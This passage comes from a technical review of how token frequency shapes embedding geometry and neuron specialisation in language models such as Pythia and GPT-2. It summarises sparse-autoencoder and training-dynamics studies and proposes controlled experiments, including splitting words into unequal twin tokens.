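Neurons can also become more specialised as a single model trains. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Ten Pythia-410M runs with different random seeds learned this early, with a median accuracy of 96.9% by step 2,000, compared with 91.7% at the end of training.

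At each checkpoint, the researchers ranked the neurons active at the subject noun by their estimated contribution to the correct choice. They then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activations with their averages had to remove at least half of the preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with activations from the same sentence, but with the subject switched between singular and plural, had to move the preference at least halfway to its value in that other sentence. The table shows the size of this group for Pythia-1B and six of the Pythia-410M runs.

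| Model | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 1 | 462 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 5 | 477 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 2 | 345 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 9 | 472 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 3 | 491 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 4 | 446 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

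In every run, the group was much smaller at step 50,000 than at step 2,000. Across the eight Pythia-410M runs without training problems, the median group size fell from about 470 neurons to 14 by the end. The groups in seeds 2 and 9 grew again late in training, though they mostly kept their earlier members.

Seeds 3 and 4 had spikes in training loss, and their groups grew at the same points. Almost none of their earlier neurons remained in the final groups. Seed 4 also lost much of its ability to choose the right verb and later relearned it. Small changes in the table may not be meaningful, because Yao and colleagues tested only group sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them.

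Early in Pythia-1B's training, two attention heads in the last layer carried most of the information about the subject, but by step 18,000 a head two layers earlier had become the most important. In the final model, a hand-selected circuit of 18 neurons and this head accounted for 78% of the preference in the averaging test and 83% in the swapping test. The circuit also worked for most other sentence types and for nouns and verbs that the researchers had not used to find it.

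Ten of these neurons responded to plural subjects in general. The model could therefore process a rare plural noun using neurons that it developed mostly from common nouns, although the study did not test rare nouns separately. This is one way a feature's frequency could matter more than a token's.

The cause of the concentration is unknown. The distribution of the training text did not change, so a change in frequency cannot explain it. Exposure increased about 70-fold between steps 2,000 and 143,000, but the learning rate also changed over the same period. Yao and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a useful but diffuse early circuit serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

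### Features devoted to a single token

Features and tokens coincide when a feature applies only to one token, since the two then have nearly the same frequency. Researchers can search for such features with sparse autoencoders, which try to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state as a sum over many learned features:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i .$$

Each feature has a fixed vector $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$, and training keeps most strengths at zero for any given input. The autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 Small has 24,576 features for 768 dimensions.

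*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* looks for features whose strongest responses are mostly to one word or its variants. The next strongest response must be at least 30% weaker than the top one, and the word must account for at least 60% of the 20 strongest responses. Word fragments do not count. GPT-2 Small had 364 such features across its 12 layers, 91% of them in the first.

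About two thirds of these features belong to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, versus 26.7% in the comparison group. Tokens in this range make up only 18% of a 50,000-token vocabulary and, under the idealised Zipf law, would make up 20% of the text. The 1,000 most frequent tokens would make up 66% of the text, but they can account for at most about a third of the single-token features. The data clearly contradict three simple explanations that the researchers tested: that features are spread evenly over the vocabulary, that they follow token frequency, and that they have the same distribution as features with several meanings.

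The peak in the middle may occur because very common words appear in so many contexts that several features represent each one, while very rare words provide too few examples for each to have its own feature. The definition could also contribute, since it excludes common punctuation and rare word fragments. Training autoencoders on text with altered token frequencies would help separate these explanations.

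To test whether single-token features matter, the researchers removed them one at a time in seven combinations of model and autoencoder, by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the hidden state. In 178 of 208 layers, removing a single-token feature lowered the logit of its token significantly more than removing other features of similar strength did.

For these tests, the researchers used a different set of features, identified by how similar feature vectors were to token embeddings. They also measured the token's logit wherever its feature was active. In early layers, that is mostly where the model has just read the token, so the logit reflects how strongly the model predicts that the same token will come next, which is rarely the right prediction. A feature can therefore affect its token's logit without helping the model much to predict that token in ordinary text.

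The effect of removing a feature did not simply follow token frequency. Removal changed the logit by −0.22 on average for function words and by −0.06 for common nouns, which are usually rarer. But the largest effect, −0.52, was for numbers, which were mostly less frequent than function words. These categories also differ in grammar and meaning.

The number of single-token features relative to the number of features in one layer fell with model size, from 1.48% in GPT-2 Small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. This is compatible with the rising selectivity of matched neurons, because a neuron can become more selective for JavaScript or plural nouns while still responding to more than one token.

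The choice of autoencoder also has a large effect. The measured share was 46 times lower in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B, a model of similar size that researchers had studied with a different family of autoencoders. Comparing model sizes reliably would require training the same kind of autoencoder, with the same data and settings, on every model.

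## How to test whether frequency shapes geometry and neurons

Most evidence on frequency, geometry and neuron specialisation comes from separate studies of different models. No published study appears to have tracked all three through one training run while changing one of them. A research group could do this in two stages, first measuring existing Pythia checkpoints and then training small models under altered conditions. Many of the steps have precedents, but the combined test is a proposal.

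### Counting and matching tokens

The test requires each token's frequency in the model's training data. Bayat Makou and colleagues counted the 300,039,168,000 tokens in Pythia's training data and found that 50,063 of the 50,277 vocabulary entries occur. The other 214 are a useful control because they show how training changes the vectors of tokens that never appear in the data. A second set of Pythia models was trained on deduplicated text and would need separate counts.

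The test should count vocabulary entries rather than words, because "the" with a space before it and "the" without one are different tokens. The entries that occur include 26,863 whole words and 16,431 word fragments in unaccented Latin letters. Their median frequencies are similar, at about 3.4 and 2.9 occurrences per million, so a frequency cut-off would not separate them. The test should therefore compare only whole words, matched for length and capitalisation.

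Researchers can use an automatic tagger to label each occurrence of a token with its part of speech, then compare nouns with nouns. Matching tokens on predictability is harder. They could use a separate reference model to find pairs of positions where a rare and a common token were equally probable. The model under study can't serve as the reference, because its probabilities depend on how well it has learned each token.

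Matching common and rare tokens on predictability selects positions that are not typical of either. A common token with a probability of 0.01 is in an unusually difficult context, and a rare token with a probability of 0.5 is in an unusually easy one. If rarity itself makes tokens hard to predict, matching also removes part of the effect being measured. Comparing results with and without matching would show how much they depend on it. Matching also discards many of the rarest tokens, so the test needs experiments that change frequency directly.

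### Exposure as a clock

At any checkpoint, all tokens have been through the same number of training steps but have had very different exposure. If a token with frequency $f$ is spread evenly through the text and each batch contains $B$ tokens, its exposure after $s$ steps is

$$E = f B s.$$

The table applies this to Pythia, where $B$ is about 2.1 million.

| Token frequency | Step 1 | Step 512 | Step 14,000 | Step 143,000 |
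|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20,972 | 10.7 million | 294 million | 3.0 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 1,074 | 29,360 | 299,893 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | 107 | 2,936 | 29,989 |

The rarest of these tokens has about 30,000 exposures by the end of training. A token that makes up 1% of the text passes that number in the second step, when the model has barely changed from its random starting point, so comparing the two at equal exposure would reveal little. A smaller difference in frequency works better, because the token with a frequency of 1 in a million reaches about the same number only at step 14,000.

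If exposure determines a property such as vector length, these two tokens should have similar values at those two checkpoints. If they still differ, the cause could be frequency or the stage of training. Frequency could matter separately from exposure because Adam scales a token's updates according to how often the token has occurred recently, not in total. Comparing many tokens at many checkpoints would help separate the effect of frequency from that of training stage.

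Some studies already count observations in this way. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) plots checkpoints by how often the training text has mentioned each entity. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) simulates verb learning with verbs drawn from a Zipf distribution, so common and rare verbs have different numbers of observations at the same checkpoint. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) examines how word frequency affects the convergence of token vectors during training. Plotting this convergence against exposure would show whether rare words follow a different path from common words or are only at an earlier point on the same path.

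Counting a token's occurrences doesn't capture all the training its output vector gets, because the vector also moves when the token is absent. A token with a frequency of 1 in 10 million occurs about once every five Pythia steps. Between two occurrences, its output vector gets a small push away from the hidden state at about 10 million positions. An untied input vector gets no gradient in between, but weight decay continues to shrink it. The group should therefore record three totals for each token: its occurrences, the probability the model gave it at positions where another token was correct, and the weight decay applied to its vectors.

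### Measures with frequency built in

The token entropy in *TopK Language Models* depends on token frequency because of how it averages activations. The paper describes its starting point as a neuron's average activation on token $d$, but the printed formula is

$$\mu_d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,d_i=d}h(i),$$

where $h(i)$ is the activation at position $i$, $d_i$ is the token there and $N$ is the number of tokens in the whole corpus. An average would divide by $n_d$, the number of times that token $d$ occurs.

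Suppose a text has only two tokens, with frequencies of 0.99 and 0.01, and a neuron has an activation of 1 on both. The printed formula gives $\mu$ values of 0.99 and 0.01 and an entropy of 0.056 nats, so the neuron looks highly selective. Dividing by each token's own count gives two equal averages and the maximum entropy of 0.693 nats, which is correct for a neuron that responds equally to both tokens.

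It is unclear whether the error affected the published results. With the study's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a neuron equally active on every token would have an entropy of about 7.3 nats under the printed formula, assuming token frequencies follow an idealised Zipf law. Most layers of the study's ordinary models had higher values, between about 8 and 9.5. If the logarithms are natural, these higher values may mean that the code divided by token counts even though the printed formula does not.

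However, the corrected formula can make a neuron seem selective for a rare token by chance. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 at a random 1% of positions and 0 elsewhere. Its average on a token with 10,000 occurrences will be close to 0.01. Among 100 tokens that occur only once, about one will have an average of 1, which is 100 times higher. Sampling the same number of occurrences for every token makes this error equal for rare and common tokens.

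*TopK Language Models* also defines a semantic entropy, which measures how similar in meaning a neuron's preferred tokens are. It weights each pair of tokens by the product of their frequencies. Two tokens that each make up 1% of the text therefore count a million times as much as two that each make up 0.001%, so rare tokens barely affect the result.

To check whether a measure creates a false preference for common or rare tokens, researchers could shuffle a neuron's activations across all positions. This keeps the activation values but breaks any link with particular tokens. If the measure still finds a preference, that preference comes from the measure.

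### Comparing models of different sizes

Measures for comparing models of different sizes should be dimensionless, like Abrahao's variance shares, so that multiplying all vectors by the same number doesn't change the result.

Even a dimensionless measure can depend on width. The typical cosine between random vectors is about 0.044 at Pythia's smallest width and 0.014 at its largest, so each model needs a baseline of random vectors of its own width. Another option is representational similarity analysis, the method used in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*. It compares the pattern of similarities between words instead of the vectors themselves, so it works across models of different widths.

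The tokens and text positions should also be the same for every model and checkpoint. This is easy in Pythia because all sizes share a vocabulary. Choosing the tokens separately each time, for example by keeping those that a model predicts well, would give larger models a different and probably rarer set.

Each model size needs several training runs with different random seeds. A single run provides 50,000 token vectors, but they were trained together, so they are not independent tests of the hypothesis. Some of the runs should also change the order of the training text.

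Untrained models show which results come from the architecture or the tokeniser. *Perturbation* (2026) measures how far a change made to a model using one word transfers to other words. The change transferred only between words that shared a token in untrained models, but between words of the same class in trained models, even when they had no token in common. Without this comparison, some of the transfer between words that shared a token could have looked like learning.

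### Controls for influential neurons

Instead of the random neurons that Liu and colleagues used, a better control for each candidate rare-token neuron would be another neuron in the same layer with a similar effect on common tokens, a similar variance in activation and an output vector of similar length. The group could then calculate

$$S_i=\ln\frac{E_i^{\text{rare}}}{E_i^{\text{common}}},$$

where $E_i$ is the average absolute change in loss when the group ablates neuron $i$. If a neuron changes the loss by 0.02 nats on rare tokens and 0.01 on common ones, $S_i$ is 0.69. This would be evidence of specialisation only if the matched neurons had clearly lower scores.

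The group should choose the candidate neurons on one half of the text and score them on the other. The rare and common positions should also have similar losses and entropies before ablation, so that confidence neurons don't get high scores automatically. No published study appears to have tested rare-token neurons with all these controls.

### Ablating frequency neurons

The quickest intervention uses an already trained model, such as Pythia-410M. Researchers would find its outlier dimensions and token frequency neurons, ablate the neurons, and measure the dimensions again. Because the hidden state is a sum, they can also calculate each neuron's contribution directly. If a dimension averages 50 before the final normalisation and five frequency neurons contribute 30 of that, those neurons supply 60% of its average value.

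Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages preserves their average contribution, while setting the activations to zero removes it. Running both ablations would show whether the neurons produce the outlier dimensions, adjust them in particular contexts, or do neither. Ablating other neurons with similar overall influence would serve as the control.

This proposed experiment would show how the finished model works, but not how its geometry developed. To test that, a second proposed experiment would start from an early checkpoint, set the frequency neurons' output vectors to zero and hold them there while training continues. If outlier dimensions still appeared, these particular neurons would not be necessary for them, but other neurons might have taken over the same role. The group would therefore have to search for new frequency neurons at the end of training.

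### Training with a different optimiser

Coupled Adam can change the geometry of token vectors without changing token frequencies. One test is to train matching models with standard Adam and Coupled Adam, then compare their rare-token neurons. If geometry shapes the neurons, their specialisation should differ between the two optimisers.

In a model with untied embeddings, however, the common shift of the output vectors cannot be what changes the neurons. The gradient that the output layer passes back to the hidden state is

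$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\sum_i (p_i-\delta_{it})\,e_i .$$

Adding the same vector $u$ to every output vector $e_i$ adds $u\sum_i(p_i-\delta_{it})$ to this gradient. The probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one token is correct, so the added term is zero. The layers below therefore train exactly as they would without the shift, apart from rounding errors. Any effect on the neurons would have to come from something else, such as a change in the relative lengths of token vectors.

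The shift can affect the neurons in a tied model because the output vectors also enter the first layer. The group should therefore train both tied and untied models, and include a third condition that uses standard Adam but subtracts the mean output vector after every step. This subtraction should have no effect on the neurons in untied models, so any effect there would suggest a problem with the procedure. In tied models, it would test the effect of the common shift while disturbing the learning of rare tokens less.

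The main difficulty with using Coupled Adam for this test is that it removes the larger relative steps that help rare tokens learn. Weaker neuron specialisation might therefore only mean that the model had learned less about rare tokens. Comparing checkpoints with the same loss on those tokens would reduce this problem. No study appears to have looked for rare-token neurons in models trained with Coupled Adam.

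### Changing how uneven the frequencies are

With synthetic text, researchers can change the whole frequency distribution. If the frequency of the token with rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$, the exponent $\alpha$ controls how uneven the distribution is. The table shows the effect of $\alpha$ in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Exponent | Most frequent token's share | Combined share of the 40,000 rarest tokens |
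|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.22% | 55% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 0.4% |

The group could write a simple artificial grammar, assign frequency ranks at random within each word class, and train the same model at each frequency exponent. Every class would then contain both common and rare words, so frequency would no longer reveal a word's grammatical role. An exponent of 1 is close to what Enoch and Dohmatob measured in real text.

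With an exponent of 0, the unigram distribution would be uniform. This removes the main cause of Adam's uneven scaling, so the common shift of the output vectors should be much smaller. It would also leave token frequency neurons with no function. If attention causes anisotropy in hidden states, as Godey and colleagues suggest, the hidden states should remain anisotropic.

Changing the exponent also changes how often each token appears in training. The token of rank 10,000 is about 2.6 times as frequent at an exponent of 0.5 as at 1, so the model trained at 1 needs 2.6 times as much text to include that token as often. The best possible loss changes too. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone has a loss of 10.8 nats at an exponent of 0 and 7.6 at 1, and the group should measure improvement relative to these values.

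*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, the closest precedent in language models, trained small GPT-2 models on natural text plus 0.1% synthetic statements comparing entities. It made entity frequencies either Zipf-like or uniform, separately in the natural and synthetic text, for four combinations. The experiment was about how models learn to compare entities, but the same design would suit tests of token vectors and neurons.

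The group could also keep frequencies fixed and change predictability. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain activity, describes a suitable method: replacing each content word with another drawn at random from the same part of speech. Word frequencies and the order of parts of speech stay the same, but the context no longer helps to choose between two nouns. If geometry depends on frequency, its relationship with frequency should remain. If it depends on how much context matters, as Abrahao's results suggest for differences within a category, the token averages should move closer together.

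Changing the vocabulary size is easier, but it cannot isolate the effect of frequency because it also changes which tokens exist. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim found that larger vocabularies lowered loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and raised it on the 20,000 rarest, in models with 85 million and 450 million parameters.

Experiments should also change frequency in both directions. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-2 on text with altered frequencies of two sentence patterns for ten verbs. Tripling the more conventional pattern changed the model's preference by 0.73 on the study's scale, while tripling the less conventional one changed it by only −0.29. To test geometry, the group could swap the frequencies of two words and check whether their vectors change in opposite ways.

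### Splitting one word into two tokens

The clearest way to change frequency without changing meaning is to split a word at random into two artificial tokens. For example, researchers would replace each occurrence of "harbour" with token A 99% of the time and token B 1% of the time. The two tokens would have the same meaning, grammar and typical contexts, but A would be about 99 times as frequent.

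Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, tested the effect of frequency in word2vec, a simple method that learns one vector per word. They chose eight ordinary words and "the" from a Wikipedia text of 482 million words, and replaced each with a series of artificial words in which every word was half as frequent as the one before. "Protestant", with 13,404 occurrences, gave six artificial words common enough to study. More frequent versions had longer vectors, and the direction of the vectors changed gradually with frequency. Frequency alone can therefore change the geometry of word vectors in this model.

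In a second experiment, Wilson and Schakel kept frequency fixed and inserted artificial words at random places in the text. The larger the share of a word's occurrences in unrelated contexts, the shorter its vector became. Common words in ordinary text tend to appear in more varied contexts, which counteracts the lengthening effect of frequency. This may be one reason studies disagree about whether frequent words have longer or shorter vectors. Word2vec has no attention or MLP layers, so the results may not hold for transformers.

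Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) applied the method to transformers in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*. They gave each of 16,000 tokens a duplicate and chose between the two at random at every occurrence. Their main model had 85 million parameters outside its embeddings and trained on 1.2 billion tokens. This takes about six hours on one consumer graphics card, so a small research group could do many such runs.

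With equal splits, the input vectors of twins had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, and more for frequent tokens. The model with duplication still performed only about as well as an ordinary one trained on 85% of the data, and its predictions worsened most for rare tokens. After Schäfer and colleagues fine-tuned the model on text with only one twin from each pair, its accuracy was 71% both on such text and on text with only the other twin. The model therefore seems to process equally frequent twins in much the same way.

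They also tried unequal splits. Twins were less similar when one was much rarer, but the similarity depended mainly on how often the rarer twin occurred, which suggests that exposure matters more than the frequency ratio. They did not examine vector length, outlier dimensions or individual neurons, so those parts of the test are still proposals.

The random choice has to be made separately for each occurrence of a token. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, instead assigned whole sequences to one of two identical copies of English. With an equal split, matching tokens had an average similarity of only 0.02, compared with about 0.8 for twins chosen at each occurrence. This is probably because a token in one copy never appeared near tokens from the other, so the twins had no neighbours in common. With a 90/10 split, the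 similarity rose to 0.28. Unequal frequencies therefore made matching tokens more alike when whole sequences were split, but less alike when individual occurrences were, so the two methods aren't interchangeable.

Merging words does not work as a reverse experiment, because it broadens meaning as well as raising frequency. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026), for example, combines pairs such as "mango" and "papaya" into one artificial word. The study also checks that no artificial word already occurs in the text, which is a precaution worth copying.

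### What unequal twins should look like

A perfect model would still need different output vectors for A and B. If A replaces the word with probability $q$ in every context, the output vectors must satisfy

$$(e_A-e_B)\cdot h=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

for every hidden state $h$ where the word is possible. With a 99:1 split, A's logit must always be 4.6 higher than B's. An outlier dimension with a nearly constant value would be a convenient way to provide this difference.

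The input vectors do not need to differ, because whether A or B appeared gives no information about the rest of the text. In an untied model, any consistent difference between the twins' input vectors must therefore come from training rather than from what the task requires, so the input embedding is the best place to look for a direct effect of exposure on geometry.

Suppose "harbour" makes up 1 in 10,000 tokens and its occurrences are split 99:1 between two new tokens, A and B. In 1.2 billion tokens of text, A would occur about 119,000 times and B about 1,200 times. The group could split several hundred words from different parts of the frequency range, randomly assigning each word a ratio of 50:50, 90:10 or 99:1. The 50:50 pairs would show how much two vectors differ by chance. Comparing checkpoints would show whether B's vector at the end of training resembles A's vector at the point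 when A had occurred equally often.

The group could also use twins to test whether a neuron is specialised for rare tokens or for difficult words. At each position where the word occurs, they would ablate the neuron and measure the loss with A as the correct token and then with B. Ablating a neuron that only makes "harbour" more likely would change both losses equally. If the ablation changes the loss for B more, the difference in frequency must be the cause, since the twins are otherwise identical.

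Such a neuron might still be a confidence neuron. Because the logits of A and B differ by 4.6, multiplying all logits by 1.01 changes their losses by amounts that differ by 0.046 nats. The group should therefore repeat the ablations with the final rescaling held fixed and the frequency direction restored. It should also measure the loss on the summed probability of A and B, to see whether the neuron helps the model predict the word at all.

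### Possible outcomes

The group should decide before training which differences would count as an effect, as Abrahao did for the OLMo checkpoints. It should also evaluate token vectors and hidden states separately, since each may have a different explanation. The table lists the main outcomes. "Twins" are two artificial tokens made from the same word but with unequal frequencies.

| Result | Account it would support | Main alternative to rule out |
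|---|---|---|
| Twins differ in geometry and in the neurons they depend on, and changing the geometry alone also changes specialisation | Frequency shapes geometry, and geometry shapes neurons | The change in geometry also slowed the learning of rare tokens |
| Holding frequency neurons at zero during training prevents the geometry from developing | Neurons produce the geometry | Removing any equally influential neurons has the same effect |
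| Twins differ in both, but changing either one leaves the other intact | Frequency drives both separately | The changes were too small, or other neurons compensated |
| Twins are alike in both, apart from the necessary difference in logits, while equally frequent words with different predictability are not | Another property of words drives both | The twins' frequencies were too similar to show an effect |
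| Twins differ in geometry but depend on the same neurons | Frequency shapes geometry, and specialisation has another cause | Single-neuron ablations missed redundant neurons |
| Twins depend on different neurons but have similar geometry | Frequency shapes neurons without acting through the measured geometry | Confidence neurons affect every token with a high loss |
| Differences between twins disappear at equal exposure | The number of occurrences matters, not the share of the text | Changes elsewhere in the model hide an effect of frequency |
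| Rare-token neurons are no more selective than equally influential neurons | There is no specialisation to explain | The sample contained too few rare tokens |
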